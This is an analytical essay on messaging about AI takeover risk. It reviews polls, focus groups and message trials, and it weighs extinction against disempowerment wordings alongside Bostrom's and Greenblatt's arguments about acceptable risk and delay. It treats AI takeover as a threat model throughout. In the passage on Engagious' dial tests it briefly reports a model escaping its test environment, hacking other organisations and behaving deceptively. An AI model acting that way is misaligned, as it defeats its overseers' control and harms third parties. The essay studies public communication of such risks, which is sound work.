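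Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages people found compelling, so their ranking partly reflects what people already cared about. Hoes and Gilardi measured how much headlines changed people's ratings. The Social Change Lab trial could resemble either study. If the researchers asked each group about acting on the harm it had just read about, the trial's ranking would also reflect existing concerns.

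In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), only 9% of British adults mentioned AI when asked, without prompting, for the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. Climate change was the most common answer, at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%. A message about AI damaging the environment therefore reaches a British public already worried about the climate, while a message about AI causing extinction usually has to introduce the idea.

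People are much more receptive when asked about the idea directly. In a 2023 poll of American voters that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The gap between 70% and 9% is partly due to asking different questions in different countries. But it also fits Trippenbach and colleagues' finding that people in five countries expressed considerable concern about AI when asked but ranked it below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem, which matters to campaigners who need votes.

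High initial concern can also hide the effect of a message about present harms, since people who already rate a danger at nine out of ten can't rate it much higher. This matters less for Hoes and Gilardi's main conclusion, because they were looking for a fall in concern about present harms, and high ratings leave plenty of room for one.

The two studies also tested different lists of harms. Messages about environmental damage did best in the British trial, but Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include that theme among their six. They found that messages about children did very well, but the British trial had no category for children and AI companions. Neither study therefore shows which message is best overall. In both, messages about extinction did worse than messages about jobs, even though the wordings and countries differed. That agreement is the best evidence in this group of studies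 that the extinction message has a real disadvantage.

### Headlines, full arguments and repetition

People who read five headlines or a single sentence about extinction don't learn why anyone expects it. Present harms need less explanation, because most people can see how software might take someone's job. A short test therefore probably favours present harms, and a defender of MIRI's message could reasonably ask how people respond to the whole argument.

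At a talk about the book at Harvard in March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. The audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The increase was 12 percentage points among people who had heard only a little about the subject and 3 among those who had heard a great deal.

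The median estimate rose much more, from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People answered by choosing a range, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, so the median could only move from one range's midpoint to another's. 61% of the audience chose the same range before and after.

The average rise was about 6% of the scale, roughly the same as the five headlines produced in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. The questions and audiences were too different for an exact comparison, but an hour of argument does not seem to have changed people's views far more than a few minutes of reading did. One reason may be that the Harvard audience was already unusually worried. Before the talk, 93% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so few people were left to persuade on that question.

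The Harvard poll had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. Kestin and Soares also asked about extinction and disempowerment in a single question, so an audience member who expected humans to survive under the rule of machines would have given the same answer as one who expected everybody to die. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments have the same problem, because their "existential" headlines covered catastrophic threats in general. Neither study separates the effect of saying that everyone would die from the effect of saying that AI might escape human control.

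Hoes and Gilardi, Trippenbach and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all collected participants' answers in a single sitting, so their experiments can't show whether a message's effect fades or grows over time. People may forget five headlines by the following week, or they may gradually begin to take a warning seriously after hearing it from a dozen sources over two years.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that repeated, prominent warnings about extinction failed to produce a mass movement in the three years after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. In their Google data, which run to September 2025, searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches about a 16-year-old Californian whose suicide had made the news.

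This is suggestive, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the warnings. Polls don't settle the matter either. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60%. The post about the British trial cites the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey for a fall from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues list the same survey among their sources for the steady figure.

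Trippenbach and colleagues admit that searches are volatile and don't reliably predict whether people will stay involved. They recommend tracking how many people join or donate to campaign groups. Those records would show whether people who first heard about AI through a warning of extinction were still involved a year later, and whether they stayed involved longer than people who joined because of a data centre.

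## How softer wordings are understood

None of those experiments tested a warning that people would survive but lose power, so they can't show what advocates should say instead of "everyone dies". In 2024, people discussing MIRI's communications strategy suggested several replacements and judged them mostly by their own reactions to the words. Later polls and focus groups give some idea of what ordinary people make of similar language.

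No short phrase gives a complete warning, which would make clear who ends up in charge, how many people die and whether humans could ever recover.

| Wording | Who ends up in charge | How many people die | Whether humans could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Everyone dies" | Not stated | Everyone | No |
| "AIs might violently take over the world" | AIs | Not stated | Not stated |
| "AIs kill a large share of humanity, including children" | Not stated | Many, but not all | Not stated |
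| "AIs overthrow the government" | AIs, in one country | Not stated | Not stated |
| "AI causes a national security emergency" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| "Humans lose control of AI" | Unclear | Not stated | Not stated |
| "AIs disempower humanity" | AIs | Not stated | Only if the speaker adds "permanently" |

### Takeover, mass death and national security

At least one participant thought "AIs might violently take over the world" was brief and accurate, and promised to try using it instead of "kill everyone". People who expect a takeover can use it whether or not they expect survivors. It fits Barnett's view less well, because he expects the main dangers to come long after people have gradually handed control to AIs.

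Duleba thought the wording sounded like the *Terminator* films, as if "plucky humans" could still band together and overthrow the robots. She wanted to convey a total loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that films help people imagine an AI takeover, but they similarly fear that heroes and killer robots make it seem like a superhero plot rather than a matter for legislators.

Another participant thought a conflict between humans and AIs was reasonably likely and that the humans could very plausibly win. If so, the films are a fair guide to an attempted takeover. But once a takeover has succeeded, a band of survivors could do little about it, so the films are a poor guide to that situation.

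Greenblatt suggested saying that misaligned AI "will kill high fractions of humanity, including their children". He kept the mention of children from Duleba's original sentence and changed only "everyone". One commenter liked this wording but found it a bit clunky. It is true in more futures than "everyone dies", but it is still a very strong claim. Greenblatt offered it on the condition that MIRI believed it. By his own estimates and his standard for an unqualified "will", he himself would have had to write "could" instead.

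Mentioning children may help less than it seems. The most compelling story in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* had an identifiable victim, whereas "their children" doesn't refer to a particular child. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people connected harm to children with real teenagers who had died. Nobody has tested whether mentioning children makes a warning about AI takeover more effective.

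One participant tentatively recommended "overthrows the US government" or "causes a national security emergency" for American officials. Officials already know they have to prevent an overthrow. But coups normally put other humans in charge, so an official might picture a human faction using AI to seize power. Another commenter pointed out that "overthrows the US government" also understates the disaster.

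"National security emergency" is even vaguer. The participant who recommended it admitted that officials might think of China or a military conflict, and that someone would then have to explain how AIs could take over and kill people. This misunderstanding could do harm, because an official who thinks the emergency is about China may want to build powerful AI faster.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which describes focus groups held in July and August, provides slight evidence for that concern. Some conservative men feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. But most of these men supported a binding international agreement, so thinking about China doesn't always make people want a race.

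A different participant drafted points for a letter to politicians, including the claim that AI "would destroy all or nearly all human value". That wording covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, and a longtermist might find it the most accurate, but a politician might reasonably ask what "human value" means. Even the people in the discussion disagreed about what counts as losing nearly everything. One called it "an utter loss scenario" if humans kept only a solar system or two. Another was less confident, because "all the stars explode" and "earth explodes" felt very different.

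### Loss of control

Greenblatt and Yudkowsky could both honestly warn that humans may lose control of AI, since the warning would be true whether or not anyone survives. But listeners have to guess who would lose control, and of what.

A campaigner who had been discussing a candidate's AI policies with voters reported online that voters were surprisingly willing to talk about losing control of AI. A sceptic replied that most people take this to mean that companies, governments and employers use AI in ways ordinary people can't influence. The sceptic compared the misunderstanding to that of UFO enthusiasts who hear that astronomers worry about "the UFO problem" and conclude that astronomers believe in alien spaceships. The astronomers are worried that people keep believing in them. The campaigner answered that politics is mostly about people with different concerns discovering that they want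 the same thing.

That answer works for someone building a coalition, but not for someone who needs to know what voters have understood. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a survey that shows how ordinary a loss of control can sound. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 issues. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" came seventh and "superintelligence" thirteenth.

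The rankings are weak evidence that losing control worries people more than dying does. The longer description of ceding control was about AI choosing advertisements and the next video on YouTube or TikTok, which is already happening. The short definition of superintelligence described a hypothetical AI with the power to shape civilisation, "potentially in ways harmful to humanity", and did not mention death. The rankings in the middle of the list were also close. Only the top three concerns (misinformation, scams and authoritarian control) ranked clearly above the bottom twelve.

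About half of the participants saw only a short definition of each issue, and the rest also read a fuller description with examples. The fuller description of superintelligence ended by mentioning the possible "end of all life on earth". Across all 16 issues, average concern was 0.14 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read the fuller descriptions, a difference that could easily have been chance. But with 200 people in each group, the survey could reliably detect only a fairly large difference, so more explicit descriptions may still have an effect.

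When pollsters ask directly about controlling powerful AI, respondents overwhelmingly agree. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 86% | 6% |
| The risk of losing control of AI is serious, and Congress should ensure someone addresses it | 84% | 7% |
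| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% | 8% |

Democrats and Republicans differed by no more than five points on any of these. Even among voters under 35, who were the least worried about AI, 77% agreed with the statement about Congress.

These figures probably exaggerate people's commitment. Some respondents agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, and few people would object to an undefined off switch, which could mean anything from cutting power to a data centre to licensing the chips that AI runs on. The statement about Congress also combines two claims, so someone who accepts only one of them has no good answer.

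The institute asked most of its policy questions as choices between two options, and the results were much less lopsided. Given a choice between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, only 21% chose the ban. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a ban. Those who chose standards weren't necessarily contradicting themselves, because the standards included measures to stop AI evading human control. But campaigners who want to halt AI development can't count the 82% as supporters.

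People can also expect extinction while believing that humans will control AI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 47.9% of Americans agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction and 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 5% agreed with both. Some of them may have expected humans to destroy themselves using an AI they controlled, and others may have agreed with whatever they read. Either way, "extinction" doesn't necessarily make people think of AIs escaping control.

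### Disempowerment

"Disempowerment" is the most accurate single word for what Greenblatt fears, but it is jargon and can sound mild. One participant in the MIRI discussion worried that people would reply, "Oh, but aren't we currently disempowered by capitalism/society/etc".

Trippenbach and colleagues found that people in their five-country survey saw technological change as something that happens to them, which added to their sense of grievance. Such people may immediately agree with an advocate who warns that AI could disempower humanity, but they may be thinking of the power their landlord or boss has over them.

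A small 2024 test had a similar problem. Two people who had been collecting arguments about AI risk showed each of about 500 Americans one argument. Before and after reading it, participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered".

One commenter said they would find it hard to answer a question that put substantial disempowerment beside extinction. The pairing suggested that disempowerment must be terrible, but many things that could count as substantial disempowerment didn't seem especially bad to them. Participants in the test and its smaller pilot rounds gave an average first estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. No one can tell how much of that estimated risk was extinction, how much was permanent rule by machines and how much was something closer to mass unemployment.

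The test also cast doubt on asking people which message they find compelling as a way to learn which one will change their minds. After reading an argument, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, though it was the third worst at raising their estimates. Another commenter noted that participants may have found it compelling as an argument about music.

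Surveys of specialists have used a clearer version of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The words "similarly permanent and severe" exclude lesser kinds of disempowerment, such as having a bad boss or being unemployed for a while. But the question still combines two outcomes that Greenblatt and MIRI want to distinguish, and the survey's heading for it mentions only extinction.

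Kestin and Soares, who adapted the question for their Harvard audience, report a median answer of 5% and an average of 16.2%. Quoting the 5% as the chance that AI kills everyone overstates what the researchers said.

"Replacement" is another possible wording. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey in which 2,000 American adults rated reasons not to develop advanced AI. The highest-rated reasons all concerned human extinction, human enfeeblement or the concentration of power. The institute's summary highlights "replacement" and "extinction" but gives no percentages for either, so it doesn't show whether one worried people more.

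Extinction did much better here than in Trippenbach and colleagues' test, where it came last. The institute first explained what it meant by expert-level and superhuman AI, then asked for reasons not to build such systems. Extinction may seem a more natural worry to people who have just read about a machine that outperforms every human than to people comparing short messages about AI in general.

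The summary also cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 74% of American adults worried that AI would concentrate power in technology companies, and 37% worried that it could end the human race. A warning about losing power therefore has a much larger sympathetic audience than a warning about extinction, but most of that audience may be thinking of power held by people rather than by AI.

*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes online posts by chatbot users who fear a future in which humans either "die out from AI" or live under total technological domination. The posts suggest that people outside the field can understand the idea of humans surviving without power, though they don't show how common the fear is.

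### Starting with present problems

An advocate could open with a different topic instead of looking for a better phrase. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that campaigners should begin with harms people can already see, such as those to children or local water supplies, and come to catastrophe later. It cites the Social Change Lab trial in which extinction came last, and also argues that an engaged public is easier to teach. A parent who starts by worrying about AI companions may learn why developers can't make these systems reliably safe, and then see what this means for much more powerful ones.

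The author's main precedent is the response to the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager. Coverage first focused on the harmful posts she had seen on Instagram. After a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death, attention moved to how companies design their platforms, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act, which covered far more than the original problem. The author hopes that testing and incident reporting introduced for present harms could be extended to the most powerful AI, but admits this is unproven.

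The argument is about the general public. The author thinks extinction can still be the right message for politicians, and notes that the campaign group ControlAI used it to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures.

Engagious ran a dial test of a message with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part. The script began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, moved on to emerging problems and then future catastrophes, and ended with proposed regulations.

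In the July round, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to support its warnings of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In the test with 500 people, an argument from expert opinion had also done worst at raising estimates of the danger.

For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face, and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that future dangers no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

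This is encouraging for people who want to introduce the risk of catastrophe gradually, but it doesn't show whether order matters, because both rounds began with present problems and nobody heard the same material in reverse. The August script also differed in other ways, including a new complaint that AI is dehumanising and an open acknowledgement that the danger sounds like science fiction. Engagious gives no sample size and had no control group. Its results suggest that a real incident makes a warning more believable, whatever the wording.

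They also bear on Duleba's worry about films. After hearing about the incident, participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot* and several *Star Trek* episodes. Engagious thinks these films and shows gave participants a familiar reference point, and they evidently didn't stop participants from taking the danger seriously. But humans usually win in such stories, and Engagious doesn't report whether participants expected humans to win in real life.

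A campaign that begins with present problems may never get to later ones. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports this objection from Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy. He fears that a popular movement would try to satisfy everyone and drop existential risk, its most important concern. The article is more hopeful and describes loss of control and gradual disempowerment as natural extensions of worries about jobs and concentrated power. Engagious found that participants supported all six of its proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. That helps a campaigner who wants those policies, but a movement could also win all six without anyone thinking about an AI takeover.

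*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* also raises an ethical objection. It expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction but criticises organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. The criticism is fair when campaigners choose a harm they don't much care about because it polls well. It applies less to someone who cares about both children and extinction and is only deciding which to mention first, provided they are open about where their argument leads.

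### An experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have compared the responses of people warned about extinction with those of people warned about disempowerment. The survey of AI researchers gave different respondents different versions of its question, but the versions varied the cause and the deadline, and all of them combined extinction with disempowerment.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Three groups would read the same short explanation of how AIs might take over, each with a different ending. In the first, the AIs then kill every human being. In the second, they kill billions, including children, and rule the survivors permanently. In the third, most people live but never regain any say over their future.

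The researchers would then ask how worried people were and whether they supported a halt to AI development, and offer them a real petition to sign. They should also ask everyone to describe the future they had read about, including who was in charge and how many people were alive. Without that question, they couldn't tell whether people had rejected the warning about disempowerment or misunderstood it.

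The difference between two alarming endings is likely to be small, so each group would have to be large. Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which is about five percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. They want an 80% chance of detecting it if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of people needed in each group is

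2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.1² = 2 × 7.85 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 1,570

The 1.960 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. The 2 accounts for uncertainty in both groups' averages. Three groups would need about 4,710 people, roughly as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their largest study. If the researchers compared every pair of groups and divided the 5% among the three comparisons, they would need about 2,090 people per group, or nearly 6,300 in total.

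Finding no difference would also be useful. If two groups of 1,570 gave the same average answer, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.07 standard deviations either way. Advocates would then have little reason to choose a wording for its effect on the public and could use the one they believed.

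## Whether a milder claim makes the danger less urgent

Greenblatt doesn't think preventing an AI takeover deserves much less effort if some people would probably survive it. In his notes for Redwood Research, he says that on typical worldviews, whether a takeover would kill 25% of people on average or 90% shouldn't much alter anyone's actions. He says the same about the chance of extinction, because humans would lose power either way. The extent to which he is right depends on what a person wants to protect.

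### Priorities for a longtermist

If an AI takeover is 30% likely, a longtermist sees a 30% chance of losing nearly all of the future's value, however many people the AIs then kill.

This view underlies the remark, in the discussion of MIRI's communications strategy, that keeping only a solar system or two would be an "utter loss". One commenter doubted this because losing the stars felt different from losing the Earth, and they didn't trust their own moral judgment enough to dismiss the feeling. The reply was that there was some difference, but that the mathematical case was strong, because humans would have lost all but about one part in 10²³ of the resources they could have used for "life and fun and goodness", which is extremely close to losing everything.

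That argument works if value grows in proportion to resources. Someone who thinks the billionth galaxy full of happy people adds much less than the first can reasonably say that one good solar system would preserve a meaningful share of what matters, and so that it makes a real difference whether anyone survives.

Greenblatt pressed a commenter who cared much more about preventing a 10% chance of extinction than a 99% chance of two billion deaths. On average, the second risk would kill more people now alive, about two billion compared with about 800 million. The commenter said they wanted as many good human lives as possible, and that humanity could recover from two billion deaths. Greenblatt answered that nearly all of those possible lives depend on humans controlling the wider universe. The commenter agreed, and concluded that survival mattered only when comparing futures in which humans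 had already lost control.

### Priorities for people now alive

When someone in the same discussion suggested that MIRI was still right about expected value, the reply was "If you're a longtermist, sure", but "If you just want to survive, not clearly." Greenblatt has granted something similar elsewhere, saying that the number of deaths isn't decisive for Yudkowsky and Soares but could be for others, since some people expect AIs to take control while humans live on in good conditions.

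With a 30% chance of AI takeover, a person's risk of dying in one is 30% if it kills everyone and 15% if it kills half of humanity, about the share Greenblatt expects on average. Hardly anyone would board an aeroplane with a 15% chance of crashing, so a person who would act on the higher risk should usually act on the lower one too. The difference matters more when avoiding a takeover also leads to deaths.

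Delaying superintelligence could lead to more deaths if a safe one would cure disease and ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population each year. If safe AI would prevent all of these deaths, about 4% of people now alive would die because of a five-year delay. For the delay to be worthwhile for people now alive, it would have to save at least as many of them from takeover. It would therefore have to cut the chance of takeover by at least 4 percentage points if a takeover would kill everyone, or 8 if it would kill half.

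| Share of people a takeover kills | Each person's risk at a 30% chance of takeover | Cut in takeover risk needed to justify a five-year delay | The same, without double counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 4 points | 2.9 points |
| 90% | 27% | 4.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 50% | 15% | 8 points | 7.1 points |
| 25% | 7.5% | 16 points | 15.4 points |

The last column allows for the fact that people who die during the delay can't also die in a takeover.

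These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. They include only people now alive and count every death as equally bad, whatever the person's age. They are based on the assumptions that safe AI would end ordinary deaths at once, that AIs in control after a takeover would do the same for the survivors, and that delay has no other effects.

Within those limits, Greenblatt's range matters a good deal. If a takeover would kill 25% of people rather than 90%, the cut in risk needed to justify a five-year delay rises from about 4 percentage points to about 16, which is more than half of the original risk. Someone who expects the delay to cut the risk by 10 points should therefore support it at 90% and oppose it at 25%. So Greenblatt is right about longtermists, and probably about anyone deciding whether AI takeover is worth worrying about, but not about everyone deciding how long to wait.

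Counting only people now alive can also make a cautious policy look bad, even if a takeover would kill everyone. One participant in the MIRI discussion thought a five-year pause would clearly be good if it reduced the risk from 5% to 4%. The participant regretted the preventable deaths during the pause but thought it would help more people overall. Among people now alive, the pause would save about one in a hundred, but about four in a hundred would die preventable deaths during it, so it would help more people only if future generations count.

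Two takeovers with the same average death toll can also differ in a way that many people care about. If one is certain to kill half of humanity and the other has an even chance of killing everybody, each person faces the same risk. But later generations will exist after the first, so anyone who cares even slightly about them should think the second is worse.

### Bostrom's case for accepting more risk

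The main published work on when people now alive should want superintelligence is Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier writing helped to found longtermism, argued in 2003 that even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they made humanity's survival more likely. In the 2026 paper, he deliberately leaves out future generations and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

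In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With a safe one, people would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom told a critic that he did not mean a 97% risk was acceptable, since the model leaves out a great deal. His later versions of the model include more factors, such as people valuing each extra year less as their lives get longer.

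Bostrom uses the milder claim about takeover to argue that people could accept still more risk. He notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everybody, citing Greenblatt and Christiano among others. He concludes that, on his assumptions, the tolerable chance of building a misaligned superintelligence is plausibly as high as 100%.

That conclusion depends on survivors sharing in the benefits. If a takeover killed 97% of people and the rest lived for 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years, slightly better than 40. But if survivors lived only another 40 years, no takeover that killed anyone could raise the average. If half of humanity died and the other half lived out ordinary lives, the highest tolerable chance of takeover would rise only from 97.1% to 98.6%.

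Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make AI safer. If their work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of about eight months for an initial risk of 20% and a little over nine years for 50%. The formula behind these figures is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the initial risk that everyone dies, and *r* is the rate at which that risk falls (0.105 if it falls by a tenth each year). *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after safe superintelligence, which Bostrom sets at 2.5% and 0.07%. If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero.

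With a 30% chance of a takeover that kills everyone, the best delay is 4.5 years. If a takeover kills half of humanity and the survivors get the long lives, *p* falls to 15% and there is no reason to wait. But if the survivors live only ordinary lives, the best delay is 4.4 years, almost the same as if everyone died. An AI that respected people's wishes might well give survivors the medicine, which would take few of its resources, but an AI that kept a remnant of humanity in a shelter might not.

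The best delay also depends on the death rate. Bostrom's annual rate of 2.5% gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it is about three times the share of people who die each year now. At 0.8%, the best delay is about 15 years if a takeover kills everyone and 8 if it kills half and the survivors benefit fully. The real rate among people now alive starts near 0.8% and climbs as they age, so the right answers lie between these figures and Bostrom's. The milder claim still shortens the best delay by several years, but it may not remove the case for delaying.

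The case for delay also depends on how much it would reduce the risk. Barnett, who gives a lot of weight to people now alive, thinks a global pause would hardly reduce the risk and might increase it by concentrating power. If he is right, a pause would do people now alive more harm than good, even if a takeover would kill everyone.

Individuals and humanity as a whole can also have different interests. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. A person will die before long without some great advance in medicine, but humanity has time to wait.

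The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's argument reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it ignores future generations and what people now alive want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

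Two participants in the MIRI discussion made different guesses about what risk people would accept, and neither cited a survey. One wouldn't be surprised if half of humanity or more refused a bet with a 20% chance of dying within five years and an 80% chance of much longer life and better technology. The other thought most people would take the bet if any deaths came 10 to 30 years later.

Bostrom's formulas also give no value to being in charge. He can include a lower quality of life after a takeover, but a person who was comfortable, healthy and permanently powerless would count as a success. People who object to rule by machines for its own sake have a reason to prevent a takeover that these calculations leave out. (Bostrom himself says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.)

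### How alarming survival sounds

People's alarm may not match these calculations. The MIRI writer who cared most about the long-run future was still horrified by the idea of family and friends being killed. Someone like that may feel less urgency on hearing that their family would probably survive, even though their considered priorities haven't changed.

Wei Dai told Christiano in 2023 that he feared the opposite problem. People might hear "a 50% chance of killing everyone" and imagine that the other 50% was a small utopia, especially after Christiano had talked at length about AIs being slightly kind. They might then prefer the gamble to holding AI back indefinitely and dying of old age. Bostrom's paper later showed that this worry was reasonable.

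Christiano said he objected to the simplified message because it was wrong, not because it was too alarming. He thought losing control of the future with a 50% chance of death was about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance. Even if it were only half as alarming, he expected the difference to matter much less than whether people believed a takeover could happen at all. Wei Dai found this puzzling, since a 95% chance of death seemed to him almost twice as alarming as a 50% chance.

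A third participant suggested that alarm works more like a threshold. If your house has a 30% chance of flooding this week, you will probably take much the same precautions as you would at 80%. But the participant added that the exact odds matter more when the alternative to extinction is very good. An even chance of extinction is plenty of reason to act if the alternative is merely survival, but if the alternative is utopia, it makes a big difference whether the odds are 1 to 1 or 20 to 1.

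This supports Wei Dai's concern about how people describe survival, but it doesn't support saying "everyone dies" without believing it. An advocate can say that a takeover might kill billions and leave the rest without any say over their future. People are unlikely to mistake that for a utopia. Kokotajlo thought extinction was less likely than not but called this "cold comfort" because some of the alternatives were so bad.

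The same concern came up when Greenblatt said that extinction was less than 50% likely after a takeover. A commenter thought 50% was a bizarre threshold and said they would be worried at 5%. Greenblatt replied that he was worried too, and that he worked full-time on reducing AI risk. His career shows that someone can hold the milder view and still be very worried, although people who work on AI risk are not a typical audience.

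### Whether certain doom makes people give up

A very high probability of death can also discourage people. In the 2023 discussion, one commenter thought "50% you die" would motivate people more than "90% you die", because at 50% their efforts could do more to improve their chances.

The reasoning holds if a given effort changes the odds by a fixed factor. For example, a campaign that halved the odds of disaster would lower a 50% chance to 33%, a 90% chance to 82%, and a 99% chance to only 98%. Someone who puts the chance at 99% might sensibly spend time with their children instead of campaigning.

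A successful ban on superintelligence would remove the danger for as long as it lasted. The "if" in Yudkowsky and Soares's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, therefore leaves people a way to prevent the outcome. Knowing that a fall from a cliff is always fatal doesn't make people fatalistic, because they can stay away from the edge.

Forecasts without the "if" are more likely to make people give up, and MIRI's staff have made several. Duleba, for example, said "we mostly just expect to die," though she added that they would keep trying while they could see any viable path. In the American experiment, hopeful appeals raised support for regulation more than fearful ones did, so an advocate who predicts doom probably also needs to explain how people could prevent it.

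MIRI doesn't want people to become resigned. *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* calls apathy the enemy, and counts "come-what-may acceptance" of whatever AI brings as a form of it. People can adopt that attitude because they think doom is certain or because they expect life under AI rule to be tolerable. Telling the first group that many people might survive could give them a reason to act, while the second group may need to hear how many could die and that the survivors might never regain control.
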